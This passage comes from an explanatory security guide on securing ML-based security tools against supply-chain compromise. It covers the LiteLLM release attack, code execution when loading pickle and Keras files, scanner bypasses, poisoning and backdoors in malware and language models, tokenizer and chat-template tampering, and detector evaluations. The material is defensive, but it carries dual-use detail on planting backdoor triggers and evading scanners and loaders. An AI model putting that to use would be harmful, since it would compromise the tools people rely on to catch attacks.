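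On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the owner's token, which gave access to every repository. The attacker then ran workflows that extracted secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could manage releases.

Requiring the account tied to the office laptop might still have stopped the attack, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the same week. According to IT-Administrator, the company wanted two engineers to be able to ship bug fixes every day. Under the relaxed rule, any two engineers could release a version together, one starting the process and the other approving it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used them to do both. Two-person approval protects against one dishonest person or one stolen token, but not against an attacker who holds both approvals. Even the laptop rule might not have stopped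 someone with the owner's rights, who could change rules.

The release workflow then built the software from the wrong repository. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that build records for the container image list the source as Berri-AI/litellm. The real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The official source code for version 1.107.0 contained no malware, so someone who reviewed it before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

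LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Before the attack, LiteLLM's *Verify Docker Image Signature* told users to check every image against one fixed public key. A customer who followed those instructions on 21 October would presumably have seen the malicious image pass the check.

The Python package was available for about an hour and three quarters, starting at 11:39 UTC, and the images for just over two and a half hours. Help Net Security lists "latest" and "main-stable" among the image tags that led to the malicious build, so customers could receive version 1.107.0 without choosing it. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the Python package, though download counts usually include automated downloads. The malware collected passwords and keys whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after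 the first data left the victims' systems, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing on 15 November. Keyless signing leaves no stored key to steal, and every signature now appears in a public log. This would not necessarily stop a repeat of the October attack, because the pipeline did the signing and the attacker never needed to take the key out of it. Someone with the owner's rights could change the approved workflow on the main branch, and Sigstore would issue a certificate with the identity that customers expect.

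LiteLLM tells customers to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0, but a simple check against the key does not verify when an image was published. The Kubernetes controller accepts an image if any listed signer matches, so a firm that leaves the old key on its list could still start a leftover copy of the malicious image.

### The example firm's verification policy

Suppose the example firm also runs LiteLLM as its AI gateway, and that the administrators' web console for its mail classifier uses TanStack's libraries. The firm writes down the source and the signer it expects for each component. In early October 2026 its list would have been:

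| Component | Expected source repository | Expected signer |
|---|---|---|
| Mail classifier | examplevendor/mail-classifier | The vendor's release workflow, main branch |
| LiteLLM image | BerriAI/litellm | The holder of LiteLLM's published key |
| TanStack libraries | TanStack/router | TanStack's release workflow, main branch |

A program compares every download with this list before installation. If a check fails, the firm keeps its current version and alerts an administrator. The firm should store the list where the accounts that install updates cannot edit it.

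The next table shows what each of the five rules in the firm's policy would have done if the firm had tried to upgrade during the attacks, assuming that the publisher supplied hashes with each release and that the firm's program could read the build records. The last row is an extra rule, discussed below.

| Rule | TanStack, 11 May | LiteLLM image, 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| The download comes from the publisher's usual account | Accepts | Accepts |
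| The exact revision is on the firm's approved list | Rejects, until someone approves the upgrade | Rejects, until someone approves the upgrade |
| The hashes match the publisher's | Accepts | Accepts |
| The expected signer signed it | Accepts | Accepts |
| The build records name the expected source | Accepts | Rejects |
| The release is at least 24 hours old | Rejects | Rejects |

A firm that stayed on its pinned versions was safe on both days. If an administrator had approved the upgrade, only the source repository comparison would have stopped LiteLLM 1.107.0, and none of the five rules would have stopped the TanStack packages.

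Even the success against LiteLLM involves some luck. A program can detect the extra hyphen that a tired administrator may miss, but it must check the right field. The release workflow ran in one repository and fetched the source code from another, so a policy that checked only the first would have accepted the image. The attacker also had access to the genuine BerriAI/litellm repository and could have put the malware there. Outsiders could have seen it more easily, but the build records would then have listed the right source.

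The firm can also adopt the last rule in the table, which is to wait a day before installing any new release. Researchers described the TanStack malware within about 20 minutes, and LiteLLM's malicious images were gone in under three hours, so a 24-hour wait would have been long enough to avoid either. Waiting only helps if somebody else examines the release first. Security companies now scan new packages as they appear, so that is reasonably likely for popular software but unlikely for a niche product with forty customers.

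Waiting also delays urgent fixes by a day, so the firm needs a way to make exceptions. Each exception should require approval from someone who cannot publish or install the release, and it should expire automatically. LiteLLM relaxed its own release rule for an understandable reason, and two engineers' tokens were then enough to publish malware.

A day's delay protects much less against altered weights than against malicious packages. Scanners can find a password stealer in a package within minutes because its code has to do something recognisable, but a backdoored model's weights look like any other model's. If the vendor's own process signed the backdoored model, it would also satisfy all six rules.

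## Opening a model file safely

After a file passes the example firm's checks, the firm still has to open it. In several common formats, opening a model file runs code that the file's author chose. That code runs before the model scores any messages, so a test of the model's accuracy would come too late to prevent it. The code also has the permissions of the program that opened the file. At the example firm, that program is the inference server, which can read all incoming mail.

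### How a model file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. For example, the instructions for restoring a date might be to find Python's date class and call it with the numbers 2026, 10 and 7. Loading a pickled model works the same way, with calls to functions that turn stored bytes back into arrays of weights.

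The instructions in a pickle file can name almost any function on the computer. If an attacker adds a call to a function that starts an operating system command, Python runs the command while it loads the file. The rest of the model may then load and work normally. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have warned about this publicly since 2011. Yet researchers have kept finding malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, including some that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control of the machine.

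Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes a model's structure in JSON, a text format for data. Loading the model can still run code, because Keras turns the layer names in the JSON into Python objects, and one kind of layer, called Lambda, holds the model author's own Python code. Keras has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block such code, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports three flaws that let a model file run code anyway. The paper also reports three flaws in Skops, a format meant as a safer replacement for pickle in scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler models.

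The developers have fixed all six flaws. But when the researchers reported one of them, Google's security team replied that "models are code" and that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

Some publishers also put Python files next to the weights, because a new type of model may need code that the standard libraries lack. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) covers around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. A firm that needs such a model should read the code first and pin the revision it has read. Siddiq and colleagues also point out that an attacker could alter the copy that the library keeps on the user's disk, and the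 original repository would still look clean.

Attackers can also hide code in the chat template that language model files usually include. The template arranges a conversation into the text layout that the model expects. Many templates use Jinja, a template language that can reach Python functions unless the program runs it in a restricted mode. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) that allowed a template inside a model file to run code.

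### The common formats compared

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a short description of them, but no executable code. ONNX describes a model as a series of operations from a fixed list, so programs in different languages can run it. GGUF packs a language model's weights, tokenizer and template into one file to run on ordinary computers.

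Nobody seems to have counted which formats security products use, and vendors of closed products rarely disclose them. The last column of the table therefore gives typical uses, and the firm should ask its own vendors which formats their products use.

| Format | Can loading run code? | What else can go wrong | Security tools that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (.pkl, .joblib, many .pt, .pth and .bin files) | Yes, by design | The file may stop loading after a library update | Spam and anomaly detectors built with scikit-learn, older PyTorch classifiers |
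| Safetensors | No | The model's code comes separately and may be malicious | Llama Guard and many other guardrail models |
| ONNX | Not by design, unless the model needs an add-on library | A model can refer to other files on the disk, and many scikit-learn models do not convert | Filter libraries such as LLM Guard, which offers ONNX as an option |
| GGUF | Not by design, but the program may run the template unsafely | Bugs in the program that reads the file can corrupt memory | Guardrail models that run locally |
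| Keras (.keras, .h5) | Yes with safe mode off, and sometimes with it on because of flaws | Before version 3.11.3, Keras ignored safe mode for .h5 files without a warning | Older malware classifiers built with TensorFlow |

Pickle remains common mainly because of PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks. PyTorch usually wraps the pickle data in a ZIP archive, so many users don't realise what they are opening. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues had put the share at 44.9% in March 2025, but they counted popular repositories of any age, so the two figures can't be used to measure how fast pickle is declining. Older repositories still matter because a security tool may well use an older model.

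Converting a model to safetensors doesn't necessarily remove the old file. Publishers often keep the pickle version for people with older software, and someone who downloads the whole repository gets both.

### Model scanners and what they miss

A model scanner usually reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the names of the functions they would call against a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions (a denylist), and Fickling uses a list of allowed ones (an allowlist). PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both kinds of list.

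A denylist misses any dangerous function that was left off it, and Python has thousands of add-on packages that could contain one. An allowlist avoids that problem but rejects every harmless model that uses a function not on the list. Some functions also have both harmless and malicious uses. Many image-recognition models use a general Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and attackers use it too, so its name alone isn't enough to tell whether a file is malicious.

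The scanner may also read a file differently from the program that later loads it. The security company JFrog found three flaws in PickleScan that show how easily this happens:

- PickleScan trusted a file's extension over its content, according to JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025). The scan then failed, but PyTorch still loaded the file.
- It could not read some damaged ZIP archives. The public record of this flaw is CIRCL's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025).
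- It compared only exact module names, as JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) explains, so it overlooked closely related modules that were just as dangerous.

All three PickleScan vulnerabilities have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*. Version 0.0.31 fixed them, so anyone running an older version should update.

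Two studies measured how well scanners work. In 2025 Kellas and colleagues used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, and also tested restricted loaders, which open the file but block calls to functions outside an allowlist. In 2026 Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, partly taken from the earlier collection. Each group included its own tool in the comparison (PickleBall in 2025, DITTO in 2026). The 2026 percentages leave out files that a scanner failed to process.

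| Tool | Test | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected | Files not scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 2025 | 10.7% | 6.3% | Not given |
| ModelScan | 2026 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 218 |
| ModelTracer | 2025 | 47.6% | 0% | Not given |
| PickleScan | 2026 | 0% | 28.7% | 18 |
| Fickling | 2026 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 12 |
| DITTO | 2026 | 0% | 0.7% | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2025 | 0% | 37.7% | Does not apply |
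| PickleBall (restricted loader) | 2025 | 0% | 20.2% | Does not apply |

A firm should reject any model file that its scanner fails to process, because some of these files are malicious and the scores in the table leave them out. In the 2026 test, ModelScan missed 7 malicious models, or 8.4% of the roughly 83 it scanned, and failed to scan the other 9. A firm that relied on ModelScan and let unscanned files through would admit 16 of the 92 malicious models, or about 17%. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out at least 7 malicious files that it could not process.

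Of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed in 2025, five called functions that weren't on its list, and three loaded further code that a scanner can't detect by reading the file. ModelTracer instead opens the model and monitors what it does. It missed 40 of the 84 malicious models because it doesn't count reading or writing files as suspicious. It also has to run malicious code to detect it, so it needs an isolated machine.

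False alarms are also a practical problem. If one in every 1,000 pickle files a company downloads is malicious, then at the 2026 rates PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files along with the malicious one. An engineer who has cleared 200 false alarms will probably not look closely at the next one.

DITTO tries to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses each suspicious function. It uses the real loading library to find the pickle data, follows the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and sends the relevant part to a language model for a verdict. This takes about four seconds per file. The results depend heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker can also write text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the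 attack in a preliminary test of this, but that is too little evidence to rely on.

Attackers can also test their files against public scanners before uploading them. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) used three methods to plant malicious code, each in 1,000 models, and neither PickleScan nor ModelScan flagged any of the 3,000 results. Zero isn't a typical detection rate, because the researchers designed these attacks to avoid detection, but a careful attacker would do the same.

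Labels on a model-sharing site have the same limits. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey as "unsafe", but all 21 were harmless. Another 685 had no valid scan result. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded seven malicious models and four harmless ones. Hugging Face labelled four of the malicious models "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and gave the seventh no final label. The two "Safe" ones were Skops files, which none of the site's scanners supported. A firm can reasonably treat a scanner's warning as grounds to investigate a file before opening it, but the absence of a warning is not a good reason to open a file on an important machine.

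### Four ways to reduce the risk

The simplest policy is to refuse formats that can run code. For example, a firm can accept only safetensors and set its loading program to reject everything else. The setting is necessary because some programs switch to another format without warning. Until version 0.13, one function in Skops used an unrestricted pickle loader to open any file that wasn't a valid Skops archive, whatever its extension.

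If the firm refuses these formats, it can't use some models, mainly older or unusual ones. The policy fails if the model needs custom code from the same untrusted publisher, or if the program that reads the file has a bug. Altered weights and tokenizers can also load from a safe format, and the firm has to test the model's behaviour to find them.

If the firm has to accept pickle, it can restrict which functions the loader may call. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting does this, allowing little beyond what is needed to rebuild arrays of weights. It blocked all 84 malicious models in the 2025 test. It also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless ones, but those all came from four of the 16 libraries in the test, so an engineer can quickly find out whether the setting works for a particular tool. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model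 that the setting would block.

Users who get an error are tempted to turn the restriction off, and some libraries do it for them. Kellas and colleagues cite flair, a text-analysis library whose loading function disables the restriction because its models need functions that the restriction blocks. The firm should check whether its vendor's code does the same.

PickleBall reduces refusals by analysing a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It loaded 201 of the harmless models, compared with 157 for PyTorch's setting, and increased loading time by less than 3% on average. But it is a research tool, and its developers had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before analysing them.

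Restricted loaders can have flaws too. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only` turned on, a setting many users had chosen because they didn't trust the file. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6 fixed it and made the restriction the default, so a firm with an older version should upgrade before it opens any more models.

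The restriction also depends on the allowed functions being genuine. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, PyTorch's restricted loader missed 961 of the 3,000 malicious models. All 961 were in the group where the attacker had also altered a library that the loader trusts. An attacker who can alter that library has already compromised the computer, so this is a reason to verify ordinary packages as well as models.

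Converting the file in isolation means opening it once on a temporary machine and saving the weights in a safer format. The machine should have no network connection, passwords or company data, so that any malicious code has nothing to steal and no way to reach the firm's other systems. The firm then keeps only the new file and deletes the machine. The drawbacks are that an engineer has to repeat this for every release and the new file lacks the publisher's signature.

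Converting a model file is unsafe unless the converter is isolated. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious pickle file could take over a Hugging Face service that converted models to safetensors, which could have let an attacker interfere with other people's models. A firm that converts several models should use a new machine for each one.

Some models can't be converted, so the firm may have to run them permanently in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. A container needs the fewest resources, but it shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the server, so a flaw there could let malicious code escape. A virtual machine isolates the model from the server more strongly but needs more memory and maintenance. Either sandbox should have no internet access or stored keys, and should be able to read only the files it needs.

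Even inside a perfect sandbox, malicious code could give the attacker's messages a low score, because a security tool still has to receive messages and return scores. Conversion is better in this respect because the original file's code doesn't run again after the temporary machine is gone.

### A classifier offered only as a pickle file

Suppose the example firm wants a second classifier that specialises in false invoices. A university group has published one, but only as a PyTorch pickle file. The firm asks for a safetensors version, which would take the group a few minutes to make, and learns that the student who built the model has left.

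An engineer sets up a temporary virtual machine with a current version of PyTorch and copies the model file onto it. She disconnects the machine from the network and runs PickleScan, which reports one unfamiliar function. Since PickleScan flags more than a quarter of harmless models, she doesn't reject the file yet. She then tries to load it with `weights_only` turned on. PyTorch blocks the load and reports the same function. It comes from NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, and rebuilds an array. The group had apparently saved some training statistics with the weights.

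The engineer checks what the function does and allows only that function, and only for this file. The model loads, and she saves its weights as safetensors. She reads the group's code for the model's structure, then combines it with the weights on a clean machine. She would have to read such code for any safetensors model that the standard libraries don't support.

She also checks that the conversion worked by running 2,000 public sample messages through both versions and comparing the scores. These should match except for tiny rounding differences, and she investigates any message whose verdict changes. The firm then records the new file's hash and deletes the temporary machine. If this takes three hours per version and the group publishes four versions a year, the extra work is 12 hours a year.

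Conversion is harder if PyTorch's restricted loading fails because the file contains a whole Python object from the group's own library. The engineer can still load the file without restrictions on the isolated machine and extract the weights. Malicious code could alter the weights during the conversion and falsify the scores used for the comparison. This gives a dishonest publisher little extra power, because the publisher could have put bad weights in the original file. The isolated machine still keeps the code away from the firm's mail server, and the firm has to test the weights in either case.

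If the classifier is a scikit-learn model with custom text processing, it may be impossible to convert. ONNX supports only some scikit-learn models. Skops supports more, but someone with the expertise to judge them must approve every unfamiliar type in the file. The firm could run the original model permanently in a sandbox, but it should then limit the effect of the model's verdicts. If the firm blocks a message whenever either the new or the existing classifier flags it, malicious code in the new one can't release anything the existing one would have stopped. At worst, the code could block harmless mail, which employees would notice. If the firm wanted to replace the existing classifier, it would be better to choose a different product.

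## Testing whether a model's behaviour has been altered

After the example firm converted its invoice classifier to safetensors, the file can no longer run its publisher's code, but the classifier's scores may still be wrong. An attacker who wants one kind of message to reach the inbox can alter the model without adding any code, and the altered model can still load without errors and score almost every message correctly.

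Attackers can alter a model's weights by poisoning the vendor's training data or by editing the weights after training. Editing can require little data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BadEdit that planted backdoors in two language models using 15 ordinary examples and 15 matching ones containing the backdoor's trigger. In many tests, the backdoors worked nearly every time, and the models' ordinary performance barely changed. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020.

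A model also has a computation graph, the series of operations that combines the weights with the input. An ONNX file stores the graph, while with safetensors, separate code defines it. An attacker can add a few operations that overwrite the score when a trigger appears, without changing any weights. Reese and colleagues left such changes out of the programme's tests because they considered them comparatively easy to find. Most models follow a published design, so a customer can compare the graph with that design and ask about any difference. If the vendor uses a private design, the customer can only compare each release with the previous one.

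### Backdoors in malware classifiers

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on security models through their training data. Vendors get many of their samples from services such as VirusTotal, which accept files from anyone. An attacker can't control how the antivirus engines there label a file, so the researchers poisoned the data with harmless programs. They changed a few measurable properties of each program, such as its file size, to match a chosen pattern. The programs were still correctly labelled harmless, so the classifier learned to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software. An attacker would then give new malware the same pattern so that the classifier would miss it.

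In the main experiment, the researchers poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 training files, or 1%. The trigger used only 8 of the 2,351 properties that the classifier measured. The classifier then detected less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger, although it had recognised all of these files before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a customer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Even with 0.25% of the data poisoned, the classifier did worse on triggered malware than random guessing.

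These figures apply to an attacker who can set the measured properties to any values found in harmless files. In practice, the altered program also has to work, which rules out most changes. The table includes results for attackers who must keep the program working.

| What the attacker could change | Classifier | Share of training data poisoned | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
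| Any property of a Windows program (8 used) | Decision trees | 1% | Under 3% |
| Any property of a Windows program (128 used) | Neural network | 1% | 0.75% |
| 17 properties that an editing tool could change | Decision trees | 1% | 56% to 59% |
| The same 17, with values that blend in with harmless programs | Decision trees | 1% | 83% |
| 30 properties of a PDF file | Random forest | 1.5% | 21% |
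| Hardware and permission entries of an Android app | Linear model | 2% | 43% |

The restricted attacks are weaker but still useful to a criminal. If a classifier misses 17% of the malware it used to catch, someone who sends out thousands of files will infect some computers. The researchers also altered real Windows programs and ran them in a sandbox. Every harmless program they managed to alter kept its harmless label, and 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked.

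It is less clear how well the attack would scale. The researchers write that vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of samples, and poisoning 1% of 100 million would take a million files. Someone would probably notice a million similar uploads, although a patient attacker could spread them over a year. The experiment does not show whether a much smaller share would be enough in a training set of that size.

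A vendor can search its training data for poisoned files. Severi and colleagues tried isolation forest, a method that picks out unusual data points. Against the more conspicuous triggers, it found all 6,000 poisoned files for the decision-tree classifier but also wrongly removed about 11,000 clean ones. When the trigger imitated combinations of values common in harmless software, it found only 204 of the 6,000. The first result also depended on searching only the 32 most important file properties. When the method used every property, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

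The example firm can't run such a search because it doesn't have the vendor's training data. It can ask how the vendor screens samples from outsiders and whether one source can contribute thousands of files without review.

Later work made the backdoor more selective. The attack in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) is meant to protect only the attacker's own malware, not every file that carries the trigger. This makes testing harder, because a tester who guessed the trigger but added it to someone else's malware would still see a correct verdict.

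### Edited tokenizers, templates and labels

The small text files stored with the weights are easier to alter. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026), a researcher at HiddenLayer, changed a language model's output by editing one entry in its vocabulary file. The model produces a series of numbers, and the tokenizer looks up the text for each one. If an attacker replaces the text for one number, the output changes wherever the model uses that number, even though the weights still produce the same numbers.

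The demonstrations used a model that could operate other programs, as an AI analyst agent does. One edit sent web requests through an attacker's server, another replaced a harmless command with a destructive one, and a third added a hidden action that stole passwords. Divyanshu reports that the method works with safetensors, ONNX and GGUF files. Further training doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so any model derived from the altered one also contains the change.

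The effect on a security tool depends on how the tool gives its verdict. A guardrail model uses the vocabulary to write "safe" or "unsafe", so an edit to the vocabulary could reverse the verdict. But it would reverse every verdict of that kind, so a test with a handful of inputs would reveal it. The firm's mail classifier returns a number rather than text, so this kind of edit would not affect it.

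Changes on the input side are a greater danger to the firm. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes an edited tokenizer that makes a model treat the word "deny" as "allow". The attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file or to the folder where the software keeps a copy. If the edit affects only one rare word, verdicts change only for messages that contain it. The word then works much like a backdoor trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to change the weights or the training data.

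*Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) reports that no public scanner looked for tokenizer edits in May 2026, and recommends signing the whole model package. Such a signature would expose any edit made after signing. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the firm can download the original model's tokenizer from that model's own publisher and compare the two files entry by entry, because further training leaves the vocabulary in place. A program can check every one of tens of thousands of entries in seconds. Publishers sometimes add entries for good reasons, so an engineer should ask about each difference before rejecting the model.

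Chat templates need a similar comparison. A template can contain conditions, so an attacker could make it add an instruction such as "treat this message as safe" only when the input includes a certain phrase. Differences between templates are common and usually harmless. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of templates in GGUF files, reports 24 distinct chat templates in one group of entries and attributes the differences to style or structure. The firm therefore can't reject a template just because it differs from the original, but a template, unlike a model's weights, is short enough for an engineer to read.

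Swapped labels are easy to spot when a tool has only two, but harder to spot in a guardrail model, which may have a dozen categories. A firm may block requests about weapons but allow questions about medicine. If someone swaps those two labels, the tool lets requests about weapons through, but the model still recognises both subjects and the total number of flagged requests stays the same. A test needs a few examples from every category to catch this.

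### Backdoors that no test can find

The weights are harder to check than these small files. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing cannot detect some backdoors. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company delivers a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the verdict on any input $x$ by changing $x$ slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$.

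One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature made with the company's private key. If the two possible verdicts are $1$ and $-1$, then

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} -h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ, and cryptographers believe that no practical way to do this exists. The tester could send a billion messages to both versions without finding a difference. This applies only to testers who send inputs and look at the answers. Someone who can examine the model's internal structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

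The other result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The dishonest company uses the agreed training method and data, but secretly chooses the method's starting random numbers. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer of random units. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which many researchers believe but nobody has proved.

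Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. Their result is much less useful to an attacker who can only contribute training data, like the one in Severi and colleagues' experiments. The signature construction works without the training data but requires the attacker to replace the finished classifier with an altered one, and the other construction requires control of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that poisoned data probably leaves detectable traces. Their proof that a backdoor can be hidden from testers who can see everything doesn't extend to the decision trees and deep neural networks in current security products.

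"Undetectable" here means that nobody can find the backdoor by examining or testing the model. If an attacker plants one in a file that the vendor has already released, the file's hash still changes. The proof therefore matters most when the firm decides whose models to buy, because a vendor that trains its own models could hide a backdoor that no customer would find.

### How well detectors work

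Most real attackers probably won't use cryptographic constructions, so imperfect detectors can still be worthwhile. TrojAI tested many detectors on models its evaluators had prepared, some clean and some with backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces the attacker's verdict, in order to reconstruct the trigger. Reese and colleagues found weight analysis faster and trigger inversion more successful on larger models.

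The programme mainly scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains that AUC ranges from 0.5, for no separation between clean and backdoored models, to 1.0, for perfect separation. Trigger inversion reached 0.99 on Android malware classifiers and 1.00 on language models. It reached only 0.71 on models that look for botnet traffic, so the clean model looked more suspicious in 29% of pairs of one clean and one backdoored model.

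The high scores came under favourable conditions. Teams received sample models, often many, labelled as clean or backdoored, and tuned their detectors for each kind of task. One weight-based detector scored 0.99 on a set of image classifiers but 0.52, barely better than chance, on models that locate objects in pictures. The example firm has no set of clean and backdoored mail classifiers from its vendor on which to tune a detector. With only one model to judge, it would also have to choose a cut-off score without knowing how often clean models exceed it. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, which caused false alarms throughout the programme.

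The perfect score on language models also depended on how reliable the backdoors were. Every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later gave the four detectors with perfect scores a small set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier test with models that answer questions, the drop was much smaller, with scores typically falling by less than 0.05. A criminal who sends 500 phishing messages can use a backdoor that works half the time, so evaluators need to test detectors on such backdoors too.

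Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research on a different approach, a scanner for language models whose weights anyone can download. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so the scanner tries to draw out poisoned examples the model has memorised. It looks for recurring pieces of text, then tests each one as a possible trigger by measuring how it affects the model's output and internal attention. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal in advance.

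In the harder of Microsoft's tests, the backdoors made models write insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models, but that the method mainly finds fixed triggers and offers no formal guarantee. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner needs the model's weights and tokenizer, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through an API.

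An independent experiment raises doubts about the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it wasn't obsessive enough to trigger it. This was one model with a vague theme as its trigger, and a fixed phrase might have appeared more often. Other triggers would be even harder to recover as a recurring phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation, or to further training of the model.

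Another method measures a model's internal activity while it runs to detect when a backdoor takes effect. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.935 for this method, but they trained each detector on inputs that contained the real trigger, which a customer wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes similar detectors that exceeded 0.99 in controlled tests, including some trained without the trigger. An attacker who knew about such a detector could train the backdoor to avoid it.

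Microsoft's scanner could help the example firm check a guardrail model that it downloads and runs itself. It can't check the mail classifier, which returns only a score and so generates no text to search. For that classifier, the firm depends on its vendor to run a suitable detector, and it should ask which detector the vendor uses and which kinds of backdoor the vendor has tested it on. If a detector flags a model, the firm should use a different model. Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem.

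### The acceptance test

The firm can run a simpler test on any tool it buys, using a reference set, which is a fixed set of test inputs with recorded verdicts. Before installing a new version, the firm runs the set through it and compares the results with those the vendor got from its own copy. As with hashes, the vendor should sign its results or send them through a separate channel.

The engineer should send the messages through the complete tool, with the vendor's threshold and an empty allow-list. This also tests the parser, the tokenizer and the label file, which testing the weights alone would not. She should compare scores as well as verdicts. If a message's score falls from 0.99 to 0.93, the verdict at a threshold of 0.90 stays the same, but something has changed. Different processors can cause tiny rounding differences, which may reverse a verdict when a score is almost exactly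 on the threshold. The engineer can recognise such cases from the scores.

Suppose the firm tests 3,000 messages and no verdict differs from the vendor's. If the tool's verdict had changed for a share $p$ of all similar messages, the probability of seeing no change in $n$ randomly chosen ones would be

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

With $n = 3{,}000$, this probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the verdict has changed for at most about 0.1% of similar messages. This limit is approximately $3/n$, so the firm would need about 30,000 messages to lower it to 0.01%.

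Because the firm receives a million messages a day, a tool within the 0.1% limit could still treat almost 1,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones differently. If it blocked all of these, the firm's 999 daily false alarms would roughly double.

The set also needs enough malicious messages. Only one in 1,000 of the firm's messages is malicious, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three. If all three verdicts stay the same, the firm can be 95% confident only that the tool's verdict has changed for no more than 63% of malicious messages. A better set has 3,000 harmless messages and 3,000 malicious ones. The 0.1% limit then applies to each group separately, which means a limit of one changed verdict a day among the firm's 1,000 daily malicious messages.

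These calculations assume that the test messages are independent and resemble the mail the firm receives. Three thousand malicious messages from one week might come from only 20 campaigns, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how the classifier handles other campaigns. The firm should collect messages over several months and include different languages, attachment types and kinds of fraud. It also has to add attacks that the classifier missed, because a set taken only from quarantine would contain only messages that an earlier version caught.

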